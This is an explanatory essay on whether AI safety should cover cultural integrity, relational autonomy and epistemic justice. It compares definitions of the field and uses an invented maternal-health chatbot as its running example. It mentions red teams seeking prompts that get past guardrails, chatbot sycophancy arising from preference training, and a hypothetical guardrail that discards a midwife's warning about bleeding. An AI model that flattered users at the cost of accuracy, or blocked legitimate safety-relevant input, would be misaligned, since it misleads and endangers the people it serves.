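# Should AI safety include cultural integrity, relational autonomy and epistemic justice?

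## What is being proposed?

AI safety tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and its best-known work deals with people who misuse these systems and with systems that go wrong on their own. Some philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers want the field to address slower and less visible damage as well: to cultures, to the relationships through which people govern their own lives, and to people's standing as knowers. The values at risk are cultural integrity, relational autonomy and epistemic justice. Writers mostly argue for them separately, and no single movement promotes all three. Other researchers would reserve "safety" for catastrophes, or for harms that an engineer can specify and test.

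### The ordinary work of AI safety

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. The report is a survey of the science and grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Much of the work towards safety is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the intentions or values it ought to serve. This definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions and values those are, and Bengio and colleagues list developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole as candidates.

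Developers build guardrails, which are training or filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful outputs. For example, they may train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions and also filter its outputs. Red teams then look for prompts that get past the guardrails. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, but failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that there are none. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model has knowledge or skills that would make misuse serious, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide about releasing a model.

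This testing is based on a short list of dangers. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority add dangers such as unlawful discrimination at scale. None of these dangers resembles damage to a culture, but the same survey has a chapter on risks to human autonomy, so the field does not entirely exclude concerns of this kind.

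Preference training, which matters for almost everything that follows, adjusts a model towards outputs that human or AI raters prefer. It accounts for much of a chatbot's manner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with two large language models given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model fresh from its initial training, which only continues text, gave George W. Bush's name and then ran on into Jeb Bush, executive orders and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had gone through preference training and other late-stage training gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

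The usual method has three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would approve of a new answer. Finally, they adjust the original model, over many rounds of trial and scoring, towards answers that the reward model rates highly. So the people who judged the answers shape how the chatbot treats everyone else. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimising too hard for a proxy produces odd results. The best known is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate.

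### The three values

Cultural integrity is a community's ability to keep, change and pass on its own culture without outside imposition. Change belongs in the definition as much as keeping does. A community that drops a custom after its members have argued the matter out has lost nothing in this sense. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) 

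raises the possibility that chatbots will alter a society's norms of interaction, empathy and authority, and with them the way communities hand on their traditions.

Relational autonomy is the idea that social relationships make self-government possible or undermine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* traces the name to feminist philosophers who wanted to keep the idea of autonomy but rejected accounts that set it against valuing relationships. On their view, a woman who makes up her mind by talking to her sister is as self-governing as one who decides alone.

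Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, and epistemic justice is its absence or repair. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, as when a doctor dismisses a patient's account of her pain because of her accent. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot understand or convey an experience because the shared concepts leave out their group's experiences.

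### An invented example: the maternal-health chatbot

Suppose a health ministry offers a maternal-health chatbot to women in a rural district. Families there decide together where and how a woman gives birth. They rely on midwives who learned from older midwives and remember each woman's earlier births. Little text in the district's language is online, so the chatbot's model was trained on little of it. The ministry's contractor hired raters in the capital for the preference training and added a guardrail that blocks any advice outside the national guidelines.

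The district is invented, but such chatbots exist. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, describe one for India that sends high-risk questions to answers prepared by experts. On 150 labelled test cases, it caught 86.7% of the emergencies. Everyone in the dispute accepts that this figure measures safety. In Nigeria, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, trained a model further on more than 36,000 maternal-health questions and answers and measured a 4.9% overall improvement. They list inaccurate advice and culturally inappropriate advice together as the risks of using language models for this purpose.

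A woman in the invented district who is eight months pregnant tells the chatbot that she has a bad headache and swollen hands. These can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure, so the chatbot should tell her to go to a clinic at once. None of the three values gives it a reason to do otherwise. They affect how it should tell her, and how it should handle thousands of other, less urgent exchanges.

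Cultural integrity concerns the combined effect of the chatbot's answers. If every reply describes birth as the hospital manual does, young women may stop asking the midwives, and the midwives' practices may die out even though no one in the district decided to give them up. People there might also have wanted to give them up, in which case the chatbot has not imposed anything on them.

Relational autonomy is at stake when the chatbot addresses the woman as a lone patient with a private choice, because that could cut her off from people who help her think. *Midwifery ethics in care, practice, and education*, a review of the field, summarises a 2007 paper on Canadian midwives in which Thachuk argued that continuous care by the same midwife builds trust and leads to more authentic decisions. But the family does not always help. In *Sociocultural determinants of nomadic women’s utilization of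 assisted childbirth in Gossi, Mali*, a 22-year-old woman recalls that she could not see how to get to the health centre while her husband was travelling. Other women there said that their parents or the notables of the camp decide. A developer who cares about relational autonomy therefore has to find out whether "the family decides" means support or control.

The midwives' knowledge raises the question of epistemic justice. Suppose a midwife types that a woman bled heavily at her last birth, and the guardrail discards the message because whoever wrote the rule assumed that village midwives know nothing. That would be a dangerous case of testimonial injustice. Hermeneutical injustice would arise if the local word for a kind of despair after childbirth had no counterpart in the chatbot's training data, and women who used it got tips on sleeping better. Giving midwives fair credit doesn't mean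 accepting everything they say, since they can be wrong and some traditional remedies do harm.

### Where the demand came from

Much of the current argument goes back to 2023, when governments and companies were quickly putting money into AI safety. That year Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal *Science* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They pointed out that large AI companies were investing in the young field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They judged the field's technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and power relations around it.

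In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a two-day workshop at Stanford that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that inclusion came up in much of the discussion. Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described AI safety as a community with its own source texts, forums and prizes, close to the effective altruist and rationalist movements. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face presented a framework for evaluating social impact that included cultural values, autonomy and marginalisation. Audience members noticed that community advocacy groups were missing from most safety work.

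### Three claims that people run together

Calls to include cultural integrity, relational autonomy and epistemic justice in AI safety tend to contain three claims. The *harm claim* is that damage to these values is itself a harm that safety work should prevent. The *participation claim* is that developers and officials should make safety decisions with the people affected. The *danger claim* is that neglecting these values causes AI systems to hurt or kill more people. *The Right to AI* (2025) moves from one claim to another within a few lines, arguing that models may fail to capture minority values, that marginalised voices therefore risk erasure, and that governance should therefore be inclusive. Each step may be right, but each needs its own support.

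A minister could accept the harm claim alone. They could think the midwives' tradition worth protecting and hire anthropologists to write tests for damage to it, without consulting anyone in the district. That would be high-handed but consistent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition of the field wide enough to include any harm from AI systems. Someone who accepts that definition still has to show that a lapsed custom is a harm and that the chatbot caused it.

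The participation claim does not depend on the harm claim, because people who bear a risk may deserve a say in it whatever they care about. Given a say, the district might ask for a chatbot that talks exactly like a hospital doctor. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, a group that includes technical safety researchers, propose requiring feedback on fairness and safety from diverse stakeholders before powerful systems are released.

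Two projects presented at the Stanford workshop tested participation in preference training and a closely related method. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held focus groups with members of four marginalised groups in the United States and turned the discussions into rules for a model. These rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a similar exercise in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Valenzuela and Harding report that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as the one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard benchmark. The audience doubted how much legitimacy such exercises confer when an AI company runs them and, in the DeepMind case, researchers still write the final rules.

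An engineer who counts only injuries and deaths, and who would leave every decision to doctors, can accept the danger claim. The best evidence for it here concerns language. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026) reports gynaecologists' ratings of three chatbots' answers to questions about pregnancy. The ratings depended on both the model and the language of the question. These findings give the engineer a reason to test in the district's language, but they are little evidence on whether ignoring families or midwives leads to deaths.

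A more general argument came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, who built on a formal result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. The result concerns a person who cares about several independent features of the world and gives an optimiser a target that counts only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the optimiser will keep trading away the uncounted features for gains in the counted ones, until the outcome is arbitrarily bad by that person's standards. At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied this to a group of people who each care about a different feature. If the developers leave one person's feature out of the target, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits.

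The argument is attractive because it starts from a worry that technical safety researchers already have. Audience members replied that it may not carry over to real systems, where features are rarely independent. A chatbot tuned only for medical accuracy might also serve the midwives, if accurate answers often include advice to see one. Being worse off is also different from being in danger. Neglecting a woman's physical safety puts her in danger by any definition, but neglecting the midwives' standing harms her only if the harm claim is true.

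Lazar's later work shows that the sociotechnical method does not require a longer list of harms. Participants at a retreat he led in May 2025 took AI safety to mean the effort to understand and mitigate severe risks from advanced AI, according to MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*. They still wanted to study those risks as part of a system of people and institutions.

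The claims can also conflict. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, who argued at Stanford for giving affected communities a share in governing AI, conceded that it is unclear whom to invite from communities that have little power. If the ministry invites the elders of the invented district, they may ask that the chatbot send its advice to husbands only. An official could describe granting that request as participation, but it would weaken the women's say over their own births, and a woman who starts to bleed while her husband is travelling might never see the warning.

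## How wide should the definition of AI safety be?

Damage to a culture counts as a safety problem only if the definition of AI safety is wide enough to include it. The definition matters in practice because a field's boundaries influence which research gets funded, which conferences accept it and whom politicians ask for advice. But including a harm in the definition doesn't make it real or urgent. The fullest argument for a wide definition is weakest where it moves from what belongs in the field to what the field should do first.

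### Three definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of the field. Under one, the *Safety Conception*, a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Any kind of harm qualifies, so the definition includes work on racist outputs as well as work on bioterrorism.

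Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view in how many researchers introduce the field. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, begins with the fear that people will build agents much more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. Many such researchers would probably agree to the Safety Conception if asked. But philosophers distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the one that guides their decisions in particular cases, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that the two differ in AI safety.

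The *Engineering Conception* defines AI safety by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards in a system, estimate how likely each one is and look for ways to reduce the risk. A project belongs to AI safety as far as it applies those methods to AI. That would include a study of whether a driverless car misreads road signs in fog, but not a philosopher's argument that almost any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, even though many safety researchers regard that argument as central.

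*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the boundary by intent, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. By this definition, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is unsafe, and one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code is insecure. Safety is narrow here in that it excludes deliberate attacks, but it covers a fairly wide range of victims, including institutions, and a midwifery tradition might count as one.

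### The argument for counting every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" should mean, regardless of how people use the term now. Philosophers call this method conceptual engineering. They propose that a good definition should explain why the projects everyone recognises as AI safety research belong together, and should help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the aim of preventing harm connects the field's standard topics, which otherwise look unrelated. Arguments about power-seeking agents, for example, have little in common with anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs that a system was never meant to handle. Preventing catastrophe connects these topics much less well, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work on small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces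 both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception leaves out the power-seeking argument. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would include projects unrelated to harm, such as inventing new forms of political representation, and the field would no longer have a common aim.

This argument is persuasive against a strict version of the Catastrophic Conception. Someone could still define the field by its main concern and welcome useful work from elsewhere. Cancer research includes a lot of basic cell biology, but that doesn't mean it should be defined as the study of all cells. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate a similar reply, that experiments on present systems could count if their lessons carried over to future ones. They object that two papers might then report similar experiments and only the one that mentioned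 future systems would count, which they think would favour people who already shared the field's outlook.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to judge which definition reduces harm best. In the *Safe Scenario*, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and politicians consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. In the *Catastrophic Scenario*, only future catastrophes affect the ranking. In the *Engineering Scenario*, a project also has to use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the last two communities would prevent less harm, because they automatically rank some useful projects lower and leave out some useful experts. They add that a company could exploit a restricted definition by talking about safety while it resisted regulation or ignored research that fell outside it.

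They also conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that AI companies should stop keeping "ethics" and "safety" in separate teams.

### Does the comparison assume its result?

In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safe Scenario, a community chooses projects by how much harm they prevent, and the paper then compares communities by the same measure. The best choice from a full list is always at least as good as the best choice from part of it, so a community that ranks projects well can't do better by ruling some out. By the same reasoning, a hospital would do best without a cardiology department, since a single pool of doctors could always attend to whoever needed them most. Hospitals have departments because doctors learn more, and judge each other's work better, when they specialize.

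The answer therefore depends on how well real communities rank projects, and a restriction might help them rank better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that research on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, and they treat this as a reason to include present harms. This ease could also bias the ranking. Reviewers may prefer an experiment on today's chatbots to speculative work on future systems because the experiment is tidier, even when the speculative work would prevent more harm. Reserving some money for research on catastrophes would guard against this bias.

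The scenarios also combine a rule about what counts as AI safety with a rule about what gets priority, but a government could adopt one without the other. For example, it could use "AI safety" only for catastrophes and give AI ethics twice the budget. Researchers on bias would then lack the prestige of the term "safety" and perhaps a seat at meetings about it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that this prestige and access matter a great deal. They may be right, but only evidence about funding and influence could show it.

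They do consider the objection that catastrophes would get less attention in the Safe Scenario. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect that it doesn't, and in that case they think it shouldn't come first.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to work out which harms matter most, and the Safety Conception provides no way to do so. It can't be used to weigh a small chance of millions of deaths against the likely end of a midwifery tradition. A funder who adopts it knows which proposals to consider but needs other grounds for choosing between them. Technical researchers' fears about dilution start with this problem.

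The Safety Conception is wide, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about power and legitimacy, transparency valued for its own sake, and justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. They explain that safety researchers assume that an outcome is harmful and that, with enough information, they could measure whether it has happened. Researchers mostly leave it to other fields to decide whether the outcome is a harm at all. This makes it difficult to include epistemic justice in AI safety. Someone who thinks that ignoring a midwife wrongs her, even if nothing bad follows, is making an argument about justice, and has to restate it as an argument about harm before the Safety Conception covers it.

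### What safety means to engineers

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) adapts a definition that safety engineers had long before chatbots existed, defining AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the harms that traditionally count are those to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health means death, broken bones and burns, along with severe psychological injury such as trauma. Environmental damage is a fairly recent addition.

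Deciding which risks are "unacceptable" requires a value judgement, because nobody can remove all the risk from a car or a medical chatbot. Habli treats this as a social decision that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in it. The claim that affected people should participate therefore fits within a narrow definition of safety. Villagers could demand a say in the risks a ministry takes with their health without adding to the list of harms.

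Good safety engineers also study much more than the machine. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson and argues that design choices about a model can't make it safe by themselves, so the analysis must also cover the context of use, the people affected, and the formal and informal institutions around the system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognise that safety engineers study these wider systems. But their case against the Engineering Conception depends on how much engineering methods leave out, and on Dobbe's account they leave out less than one might expect. A study of how a chatbot changes relations between midwives and clinics might count as AI safety under that conception, though the philosophical argument about power-seeking still would not.

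Engineers have a further reason to object when AI researchers equate safety with alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) separates what a system should do from what would make it safe, and criticises AI developers for assuming that a system is safe if it does what its makers intend. A chatbot could do exactly what the ministry wants and still fail a safety analysis, because the ministry overlooked something.

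### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli use the engineers' definition as a baseline and ask how far AI researchers and governments have moved from it. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts related to harm gradually widen. In one of his examples, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" to mean intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning then widened *vertically*, to include milder cases such as a single unkind act, and *horizontally*, to include new kinds of cases such as harassment at work or online.

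Fearnley and Habli find both movements in AI. Safety has crept vertically from trauma towards everyday mental wellbeing, and researchers now discuss anxiety, loneliness and dependence on chatbots as safety problems. Horizontally, it has come to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software or damage to democratic institutions, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) propose a further class of safety concerns about people's emotional lives, including damage to relationships and what they call affective self-alienation. They say existing frameworks treat such harms narrowly or not at all.

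If the engineers' usage is the right place to start, existential risk is also a later addition to AI safety. A researcher who objects that social harms have crept into a field about catastrophe is then defending an earlier expansion of the term. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". On these accounts, social harms are the later addition. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the original meaning, because they took the term from different people.

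Fearnley and Habli count the loss of human agency, autonomy and control over the future as existential risks, alongside death. This is in effect their reply to anyone who doubts that extinction is a new kind of harm, given that engineers have always counted deaths. It also weakens the argument that AI safety should be limited to catastrophes because autonomy is foreign to it. If humanity's loss of self-government would be a safety problem, then AI safety already covers loss of self-government. The remaining disagreement about a pregnant woman and a chatbot is over scale and whether she has lost any self-government.

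Fearnley and Habli support their account with examples from government papers, research and the EU's AI Act. They show convincingly that the wide usage exists and that respectable institutions have adopted it. They give less evidence about how quickly it spread, because they don't count how often people used "safety" in each sense from year to year. They also acknowledge that part of the difference is between safety in general and AI safety in particular.

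Supporters of a wider definition say it encourages developers to study how technical faults, users and institutions combine to produce harm. It could also improve safety cases, the structured arguments that companies in industries such as transport and energy write to show that a system is acceptably safe. Companies would have to state which harms they had considered and for whom the remaining risk was acceptable.

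A wide definition causes quarrels within the field and may make the term "AI safety" meaningless. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti imagined America's workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli add that mixing safety with other good qualities makes it harder to design tests and see trade-offs, and can help companies pass off general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

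Tasioulas has a point, because governments can easily sign a longer list, but engineers have to act on each item. The list also has no obvious end. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, includes calls to add harms connected with climate change, warfare, policing and the algorithms that decide who qualifies for benefits.

Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, and that the old engineering definition could miss serious damage. They refuse to call the whole change progress or decline, and ask researchers to state which definition they use. This is sensible advice, but a developer who follows it still has to decide what to test before a release.

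### Stopping at psychological harm

*Risk of What?*, a draft paper by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), had already proposed a limit to the definition. It would add psychological harm to the engineers' list but leave out systemic harm, meaning widespread damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems. "Safe AI" would then concern physical and psychological harm, while "ethical AI" would also cover social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. Damage to a culture would count as an ethical problem rather than a safety problem, though it could still be grave.

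Their main reason is practical. In a safety assessment, someone has to identify a hazard, analyse the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms take a long time to develop and depend on politics, culture and economics, so testers can't find them by looking at a model's outputs. Psychological harm is more manageable, and Fearnley and colleagues show how engineers might handle it with a bow-tie diagram. They put an unwanted event, such as an abusive reply from a chatbot, in the middle. The causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left, and preventive measures such as adversarial testing go between the causes and the event. The consequences, from minor to major psychological harm, go on the right, and measures that limit the damage, such as a cap on chatbot use, go between the event and the consequences.

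They set a low threshold for psychological harm that includes frustration and sadness. But a chatbot that frustrates people is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. Some safety engineers also seem to be broadening what they count as harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, observes that safety work "increasingly" counts some psychological harm, and mentions sycophancy as a possible cause.

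The boundary is hard to defend where they draw it. Ecological damage is also slow, indirect and entangled with politics, yet engineers learned to assess it with specialists' help. Fearnley and colleagues cite that success as a model for working with mental-health professionals. Anthropologists might similarly help engineers assess damage to customs. The comparison is imperfect, because most people agree that a poisoned river is damaged, whereas members of a community may disagree about whether a change in its customs is damage. So the case for leaving out systemic harms is strong when people dispute whether an outcome is bad, and weaker when the outcome is plainly bad but slow to arrive.

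Harms outside a narrow definition of safety can also lead to harms inside it. Fearnley and colleagues describe Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out sooner, and tired clinicians make mistakes. A change in who does which work would then have led to psychological harm for clinicians and physical harm for patients. The same could happen to midwives if a chatbot answered all the routine questions they usually get.

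### What researchers publish and whose definition counts

One can look at what safety researchers do instead of arguing about the ideal definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of academic papers for AI-related terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the total.

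The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The second largest dealt with lack of monitoring, which includes opaque models, and the third with systems whose designers had misunderstood what was required of them. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers that directly discuss existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary work of making technology reliable. They call for a pluralistic conception of the field that has room for people with different motives and methods, and they insist that existential risk still deserves study.

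The review shows that safety research covers more than existential risk, but it is a less reliable measure of how much of the research is about other topics. Its search terms favoured papers on noisy data, because these usually describe their methods as "robust", although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discarded papers that gave no safety motive. They left out the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and included only part of the non-peer-reviewed research from AI companies. They acknowledge most of these limits. The review also doesn't cover the nearly three years of research published since the search.

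The review also gives little support for including cultural integrity, relational autonomy or epistemic justice in AI safety. The range of work it documents mainly concerns reliability, control, privacy and defence against attacks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention the worry that opaque systems diminish human agency, but none of their eight types of risk resembles damage to a culture or a wrong done to someone as a knower. They also excluded papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons, which could rule out many studies of medical chatbots.

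*Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a language model to classify research papers, acknowledges that much depends on the starting definition. It uses a narrow one, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because that definition determines which risks make AI companies act under their own safety frameworks. This choice is not a judgment about whether racial harm should count as a safety problem. Together with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the paper suggests that companies act on only a few of the many kinds of harm that researchers publish on.

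In a 2024 article, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community behind much of the catastrophic outlook and the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning its shared habits for producing and judging knowledge. They report that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) draws on their work and connects this culture with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things, and with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to take people beyond their biological limits. These origins don't show that the Catastrophic Conception is false, but they help explain why it seems natural to one community and strange to others.

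Wang calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something different communities can work on together without agreeing on its definition. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Alondra Nelson led, counted discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. In a London speech around the time of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked rhetorically whether explicit deepfakes are "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Wang takes Harris to be asking "safety for whom?"

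A vague term can bring together people with different priorities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, addressed concerns of both civil-rights advocates and biosecurity experts. But officials who have to approve or reject a particular system need a definite standard, and governments have not kept to one definition. Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

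### The maternal-health chatbot under each definition

Suppose the invented chatbot in the rural district has the five effects below. The "traditional" column uses the engineers' list of harms to health, property and the environment, and the last column adds psychological harm.

| Effect | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception | Traditional list | Traditional list plus psychological harm |
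|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misses signs of dangerously high blood pressure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It discards a midwife's message about heavy bleeding at an earlier birth | Yes | No | Yes, as a danger to the mother | Yes, as a danger to the mother | Yes, as a danger to the mother |
| It answers despair after childbirth with tips on sleeping better | Yes | No | Yes, if engineers can analyse the hazard | Only if the injury is severe | Yes |
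| It draws a woman away from relatives who help her to think | Yes, if this harms her | No | Only if engineers can trace the effect | No | Only for distress |
| The midwives' practices die out | Yes, if this is a harm and the chatbot contributed | No | Only if engineers can trace the effect | No | Only for distress |

Under a strict Catastrophic Conception, even a mother's death from a missed warning falls outside AI safety. People who hold that view don't think the death is acceptable, but they would leave such cases to doctors and the regulators of medical products. Still, people who want a narrow definition disagree among themselves about this exclusion. An engineer concerned with preventing death and injury would rank the missed warning first, and would have as much reason as any anthropologist to reject a definition that left it out.

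The discarded message counts as a safety problem under the other definitions because it endangers the mother. If the midwife had instead written about which foods women in the district eat after a birth, and nothing medical depended on it, the guardrail would discard the message because of the same prejudice, but the engineers would have no injury to assess. A definition based on injury therefore covers testimonial injustice only when the injustice is also dangerous. The Safety Conception could also cover the harmless-looking case if someone showed that losing credibility in this way harms the midwife.

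The Safety Conception's answers in the last two rows are conditional because no definition can settle whether the relatives supported or controlled the woman, or whether the district wanted to keep the midwives' practices.

The ministry never asked the district whether it wanted a chatbot. The table leaves this out because it is a failure of legitimacy, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini place outside AI safety, and the ministry could prevent all five effects without correcting it. Habli's rule that affected people should help judge which risks are acceptable would require officials to consult them, but only about the system's benefits and risks.

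## What is cultural integrity, and do AI systems damage it?

Before AI researchers took up the term "cultural integrity", lawyers used it to defend Indigenous peoples against governments that tried to absorb them into the majority. AI systems put a different kind of pressure on a culture, because people mostly choose to use them and their developers needn't intend any change. Experiments show that writing assistants can, within minutes, change how people describe their own customs. There is much less evidence that such changes damage a culture, and some critics doubt that a culture is the right thing to protect.

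### A right against assimilation

In 1957 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted a convention based on the expectation that Indigenous peoples would gradually merge with the rest of the population. Its replacement, ILO Convention 169 of 1989, requires governments to respect the integrity of these peoples' values, practices and institutions. Only about two dozen states have ratified it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, has far wider support but isn't a treaty.

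Two articles of the Declaration are most relevant to AI. Under Article 8, Indigenous peoples have a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture, and governments must prevent actions whose aim or effect is to deprive them of their integrity as distinct peoples. The mention of effects matters because no developer sets out to destroy a culture. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have a right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, oral traditions and designs. A company that copied a people's healing songs into its training data without permission would go against this article even if the people kept singing them as before.

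James Anaya, a legal scholar who later became the UN's special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, set out the best-known version of the idea in his 1996 book *Indigenous Peoples in International Law*. He treated cultural integrity as one of the norms that make up self-determination, alongside non-discrimination, control of land and resources, social welfare and self-government. The International Law Association (2012) quotes his view that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples creates no special rights but applies universal human rights to Indigenous peoples' circumstances.

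On that view, other communities can appeal to the same underlying rights, but they can't simply claim Article 31. India's population isn't an Indigenous people in the Declaration's sense, and the invented district with the maternal-health chatbot may not be one either. Applying the idea to Indian or Japanese culture as a whole extends it by analogy to nations that have their own governments to defend them. The analogy is also inexact because Corntassel's *Cultural Restoration in International Law* discusses cultural harm mainly in terms of practices tied to land and water, whereas AI systems affect a culture through its language, images and records.

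Metcalf, in *Indigenous Rights and the Environment*, compares a model of Indigenous rights based on cultural integrity with one based on self-determination. In the invented district, the chatbot would damage cultural integrity if it caused the midwives' practices to die out. The ministry would violate self-determination if it introduced the chatbot without asking the district, even if every custom survived. Garcia and Lixinski, in *Beyond Culture*, criticize international courts for relying on simplified, fixed ideas of culture and neglecting Indigenous peoples' other interests. A people that mainly wants jobs or a share of the profits may then have to present its demand as a tradition.

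### Cultural safety and cultural sensitivity

Cultural safety is a different idea from cultural integrity and comes from nursing. Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse and teacher, developed it in New Zealand from the late 1980s. By her account, the phrase came from a Māori student at a 1988 meeting, who had heard a lot about legal, ethical and clinical safety and asked about cultural safety. Ramsden wanted nurses to examine their own attitudes and their power over patients rather than memorise Māori customs, and she made the patient the judge of whether the care was safe. On this view, a nurse who demeans a patient's identity gives unsafe care however good her technique is, and the patient may not come back.

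Cultural sensitivity is less demanding. It means noticing differences and avoiding offence, and a nurse or a developer can judge for herself how well she does it.

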